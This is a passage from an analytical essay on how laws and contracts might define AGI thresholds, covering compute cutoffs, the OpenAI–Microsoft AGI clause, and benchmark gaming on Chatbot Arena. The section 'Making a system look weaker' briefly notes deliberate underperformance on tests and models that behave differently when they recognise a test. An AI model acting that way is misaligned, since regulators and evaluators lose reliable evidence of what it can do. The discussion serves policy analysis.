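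These laws disprove the broadest version of Goertzel and Pitt's claim, because their rules about advanced AI are clear enough for government policy. But neither law is meant to identify proto-AGI. Both also apply only to models with a general range of uses, and "general" is a vague word. European officials have reduced the uncertainty with guidelines that give examples, such as a model built only to play chess, which falls outside the rules. The European rules now combine a numerical threshold with clear cases, and most disputes will concern models in between.

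A computing threshold can also become a worse guide to ability over time. Suppose developers need half as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability. Three years after California set its threshold, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations to match a model that once took 10²⁶, and the law would no longer cover the new model. Age limits do not have this problem, because 18-year-olds do not become more mature every year. Legislators can reduce the error by revising the threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk, and developers above it can argue that their model does not pose one.

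A stipulated threshold removes the vagueness completely. It also avoids the problem of dimensions by using one quantity that everyone can measure, although that quantity tracks ability imperfectly. It can also provide a fixed human standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define AGI because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. This is a serious objection to a mathematical theory of AGI, but a regulator can name a comparison group, as Burnell and colleagues did with adults who have at least a secondary education.

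The disagreement about meaning remains, but it need not prevent action within one country. A parliament can define a word in a law, and a company that disagrees with the definition must still obey. States negotiating a treaty have no parliament above them, so they would have to agree on a numerical threshold, who measures whether it has been reached and who may change it. A state that expected to reach the threshold first would have a reason to want it higher.

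### Thresholds for specific abilities

A government could also drop the general label and set a separate threshold for each ability it fears. Amodei's June proposal took this approach, with tests for four kinds of risk. A system that crossed the threshold for cyberattacks would face restrictions even if it did badly at everything else.

This is the best answer to the problem of dimensions, because nobody has to combine the scores. System B would trigger the rules for whatever dangerous things it could do, even if its three zeros gave it a low average. This approach also avoids most of the dispute about what AGI means. Huang and Marcus could agree on whether Astra can break into a bank's network without agreeing on whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that research on what systems do and on their risks can continue without the label. The label needs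 a definition only when a law, a contract or a public claim depends on it.

The threshold for each ability is also vague. A chemistry textbook gives a would-be poisoner some help, so a rule about weapons has to specify how much help is too much. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure on their own. A regulator might restrict any model that raises this to 20%, but would have no special reason to choose 20% over 19%. Legislators can again settle the matter by stipulating a cutoff, so the two replies work better together than either does alone.

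Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations. A law might restrict any system that can do half of all AI research tasks or break into half of a set of test networks. A system that scored 45% on both would be exempt, even though it might break into networks to steal computing power and then use that power to improve itself. Goertzel and Wigmore expected general intelligence to depend on parts that do much more together than separately. If they were even partly right, regulators would also have to test abilities in combination, and the number of pairs alone grows from six for four abilities to 45 for ten.

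A list also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Goertzel and Pitt were looking for a rule about precursors of AGI because a system with general ability could do harm in ways nobody had listed. A government that relies on specific thresholds can act without defining AGI, but it must keep adding to the list as new abilities appear.

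## The objection that the thresholds can be manipulated

An exact threshold is of little use if an interested party can choose which side of it a system falls on. In upward manipulation, someone claims too early that a system has crossed the threshold, to gain money, prestige or release from a contract. In downward manipulation, someone denies that it has crossed, to keep rights that would end at the threshold or to avoid duties. OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that gave them opposite motives to manipulate the threshold for almost seven years, until they removed it.

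### Who gains from moving the line

A developer that needs investors benefits if they believe it has built AGI, and so do its suppliers. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, claimed that AGI had arrived, which Gary Marcus disputed. People can also benefit from exaggerating someone else's system, as when a contractor who wants military spending on AI leads officials to overestimate how close a Chinese model is to AGI. Even a warning can work as advertising, because a model described as too dangerous to sell sounds powerful. Critics suspected Anthropic of this when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

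A developer just below a legal threshold avoids audits, reports and delays. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, it could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly under the 10²⁵ at which the law presumes systemic risk, and put the rest of its effort into better data. A state bound by a treaty would have a similar motive, and so would a business partner whose licence expires when AGI arrives.

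The same company may want to tell investors that it has reached AGI and tell a regulator that its model is an ordinary office assistant. If the two audiences use different definitions, it might not be lying to either of them.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) discusses this alongside OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work and requires it to be highly autonomous. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. VentureBeat noted that the board had six members. Under these terms, a few OpenAI board members could end Microsoft's rights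 by making a judgment that nobody knew how to check.

The companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. The Information, which saw documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported that AGI would require systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, however, a model must actually generate that profit.

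The threshold is easier to manipulate if OpenAI only has to show that a system could earn $100 billion than if it must already have earned the money. An accountant can check past earnings, and OpenAI was then losing about $5 billion a year. Future earnings have to be forecast, and OpenAI might have made an optimistic forecast before selling anything. A company also has some control over its actual profits, since it can postpone them by spending more on research or bring them forward by cutting back. Even so, the profit test favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could no longer end the licence just by judging a system to be intelligent enough.

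Reports disagree about how much Microsoft stood to lose. Futurism, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that it would lose access to OpenAI's future products. But a source quoted in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Futurism also reported that Sam Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. Each man's opinion matched his company's interest, so neither would have been a good judge of the question, even if both were sincere.

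In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The new agreement also made such a declaration matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. At the later reported rate of 20%, verification a year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion if its revenue that year had been $50 billion.

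The panel could reject a false claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, but it could not stop OpenAI from delaying a true one, because it could act only after OpenAI made a claim. OpenAI had a reason to delay, since until it declared AGI, limits on computing power applied to any models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. Microsoft did not announce who would choose the panel's experts or what definition of AGI they would use.

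The clause ended on 27 April 2026, before any panel had given a verdict. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break the existing contract. But Microsoft also wanted the clause removed. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with its position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), adding that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

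| Version | Test for AGI | Who could move the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board alone |
| 2023, as reported | About $100 billion in profits, earned or possible | OpenAI, through its forecasts and spending, though Microsoft could dispute the figures |
| October 2025 | A definition the companies did not announce | OpenAI could start the process, but the panel had to agree |
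| April 2026 | None | Nobody, because fixed dates and a cap replaced the test |

When Greg Brockman suggested in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, payments and licences no longer depended on whether he was right. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have needed to know immediately whether he was speaking for himself or invoking the contract.

### Goodhart's law

The profit test is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Real ability is the simplest explanation for a high score when nobody is rewarded for it, but once money depends on the score, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve improving the ability.

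AI developers have strong reasons to seek high scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time. Willison (2025) wrote that investors were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

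### How a score can rise without the ability

A developer may train a model on the test itself, sometimes by accident, because questions and answers from published tests spread across the web. The model can then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Training on similar questions is harder to condemn, but it can also make a score misleading.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That is a fair limit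 on the finding, but a fixed test used as a legal threshold could still be manipulated in this way.

Developers can also report results selectively or choose favourable conditions. Reiter (2025) describes a researcher who tried to repeat OpenAI's result for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter thought OpenAI's changes to the test might be justifiable, but that they made comparisons with other systems meaningless. The same difficulty arose with GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses. Neither score is false, so a company can honestly quote whichever suits it.

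### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also raise its score without access to the questions, by submitting many private versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores highest. Singh and colleagues looked for this practice in records of about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. Google had tested 10 and Amazon 7, according to The Decoder's summary.

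Each score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high. Submitting more private versions also yields more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues submitted three versions instead of one, the share of user requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

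They also tested the effect on scores, with models from Cohere, the company where several of them worked.

| Versions submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The simulation therefore shows that the practice works in principle, but it doesn't measure how much anyone has gained from it.

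LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win about 51.6% of contests against an equal model. It expects this gain to disappear as new users vote after the release. It also notes that the scores of the identical copies differ by less than their margins of error, about 20 points each way. If luck is the only concern, LMArena probably has the better argument.

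The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B are a more serious problem. If voters really do prefer one, later votes will not remove its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it helps developers find their best model. But voters may prefer a friendlier tone or a longer answer, and a developer that picks versions by votes will get more of whatever voters like. If a law set its threshold at 1,080 points, one version would be above it and the other below, although both were candidates for the same product.

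Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere competes on the Arena and had complained that users saw its models too rarely. LMArena was defending its main product. It denies favouring large companies and says that any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows. The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much private testing helped Llama 4.

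### Making a system look weaker

A developer could use the same methods to stay below a threshold, by submitting the weakest version of its model, giving it too little time or using an unsuitable harness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed games that it could solve with better settings. This was apparently unintentional, but a developer could produce the same result on purpose. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

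Failure is much easier to fake than success, because a strong system can always give a wrong answer, while a weak one cannot solve a hard new problem. A developer can also leave a system untested, or keep it for internal use, where no public leaderboard will rank it. Most research on gaming benchmarks is about inflated scores because companies have so far mostly wanted high ones. That may change if governments attach expensive duties to high scores.

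### How well the defences work

Secret questions protect a test from memorisation, but they stay secret only until someone uses them, because an evaluator usually sends them to a model on the developer's own computers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who host their own models receive every request that Arena users send to those models. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators that hide some or all of their methods, and counts Scale AI among these evaluators. Scale AI runs its own leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

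If outside evaluators have enough access to a model, its developer no longer controls how the test is run or which results are published. That access usually depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that a plan for the two companies to examine each other's models reached the contract stage and then collapsed. A rival has the skill to find weaknesses and a motive to look for them, but it might also learn trade secrets or exaggerate what it finds. An evaluator with the legal power to require access would not need the developer's consent.

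Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to change them after seeing a result. LMArena now keeps a public log of changes to its method, so outsiders can at least see when a rule changed. But developers also know exactly what to aim for when a rule is fixed. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A developer could avoid the label by testing exactly 10. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. That would do more to stop selective reporting, since developers could no longer hide their failures.

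It is probably best to publish the rules and keep the questions secret. Even then, the rules last only as long as the people who can change them want to keep them. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, replaced a definition worth billions of dollars when both preferred a different deal, and nobody else had a say.

Using several tests helps against exaggeration if a system has to pass them all. Suppose gaming gives an undeserving system a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests. Its chance of passing all five is 0.001%, but its chance of passing at least one is 41%, so a company that can choose which result to quote gains from having more tests. In practice the tests are not independent, because a single trick in training may raise several scores.

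A developer may instead want to hide an ability. If a rule applies only when a system passes all five tests, the developer can avoid it by deliberately failing one. If passing any one test triggers the rule, the developer has to fail all five. A contract that grants money or rights for reaching AGI should therefore require a pass on every test, while a safety rule should apply after a pass on any one, even though this will cause more false alarms.

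### Results that are costly to fake

Some achievements are much harder to exaggerate than a test score. If a model proves a famous conjecture in the proof-checking program Lean, a computer can verify that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, but they do not have to trust the company or understand the whole proof. The model also cannot have memorised the answer if the problem was still open.

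Laboratory experiments can provide a similar check on protein designs. If a company says its model has designed a protein that attaches to a particular target, a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it attaches. This evidence takes longer to get than a checked proof and is less certain because experiments have errors, but an independent laboratory can repeat the experiments.

Neither check shows who did the work. Experts may have chosen the approach and discarded hundreds of bad attempts before the model found a good one. Companies also choose which successes to show, and one that tries 1,000 open problems and solves 10 can announce the 10 without mentioning the other 990. The 10 proofs are still real, and even one shows that the system can sometimes do such work. But an employer or a regulator would also want to know how often it succeeds, and the proofs don't show that unless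 the company registers its attempts in advance.

Such results are also evidence about particular abilities, not general ones. They don't prevent downward manipulation, because a developer that wants to seem behind can keep its proofs private.

### Whether a manipulable threshold is worse than none

A bad threshold can do harm that would not occur without one. If officials rely on a test that developers have learned to fail deliberately, they may leave a dangerous system alone. A false claim of AGI may also alarm rival states more if it comes with a certificate. And developers may spend months improving a score instead of the product or its safety.

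But without a threshold, people with a stake in whether AGI has arrived still make claims about it, and outsiders have even less to check those claims against. Singh and colleagues could examine the Arena because it recorded votes and had public rules. Nobody could audit an executive's opinion that AGI has arrived in the same way. A threshold that developers can manipulate is therefore often better than none, if evaluators can revise it and a low score does not exempt a system from all other scrutiny.

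How developers try to manipulate a threshold depends on what follows from crossing it. If crossing brings only duties, few developers will cheat to get over it, and evaluators can concentrate on finding hidden abilities. If it brings only money or rights, evaluators can concentrate on checking for inflated claims. The most difficult case is a single label that brings both duties and benefits, since developers will then claim it when talking to investors but avoid it with regulators.

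A legislature could use this conflict by treating a company's public claim of AGI as enough to trigger the safety duties. The company would then have to choose between the publicity and the lighter rules. It might avoid the term, as OpenAI's official account did at the release of GPT-6 Astra, and let its executives or suppliers use it instead. The law would have to cover their statements too, or rely on tests of the system.

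OpenAI and Microsoft avoided the problem by using dates. Neither company can change when 2030 arrives, so a date works well for ending a payment. A date would work badly for a safety rule, because a dangerous system might arrive years before or after it.
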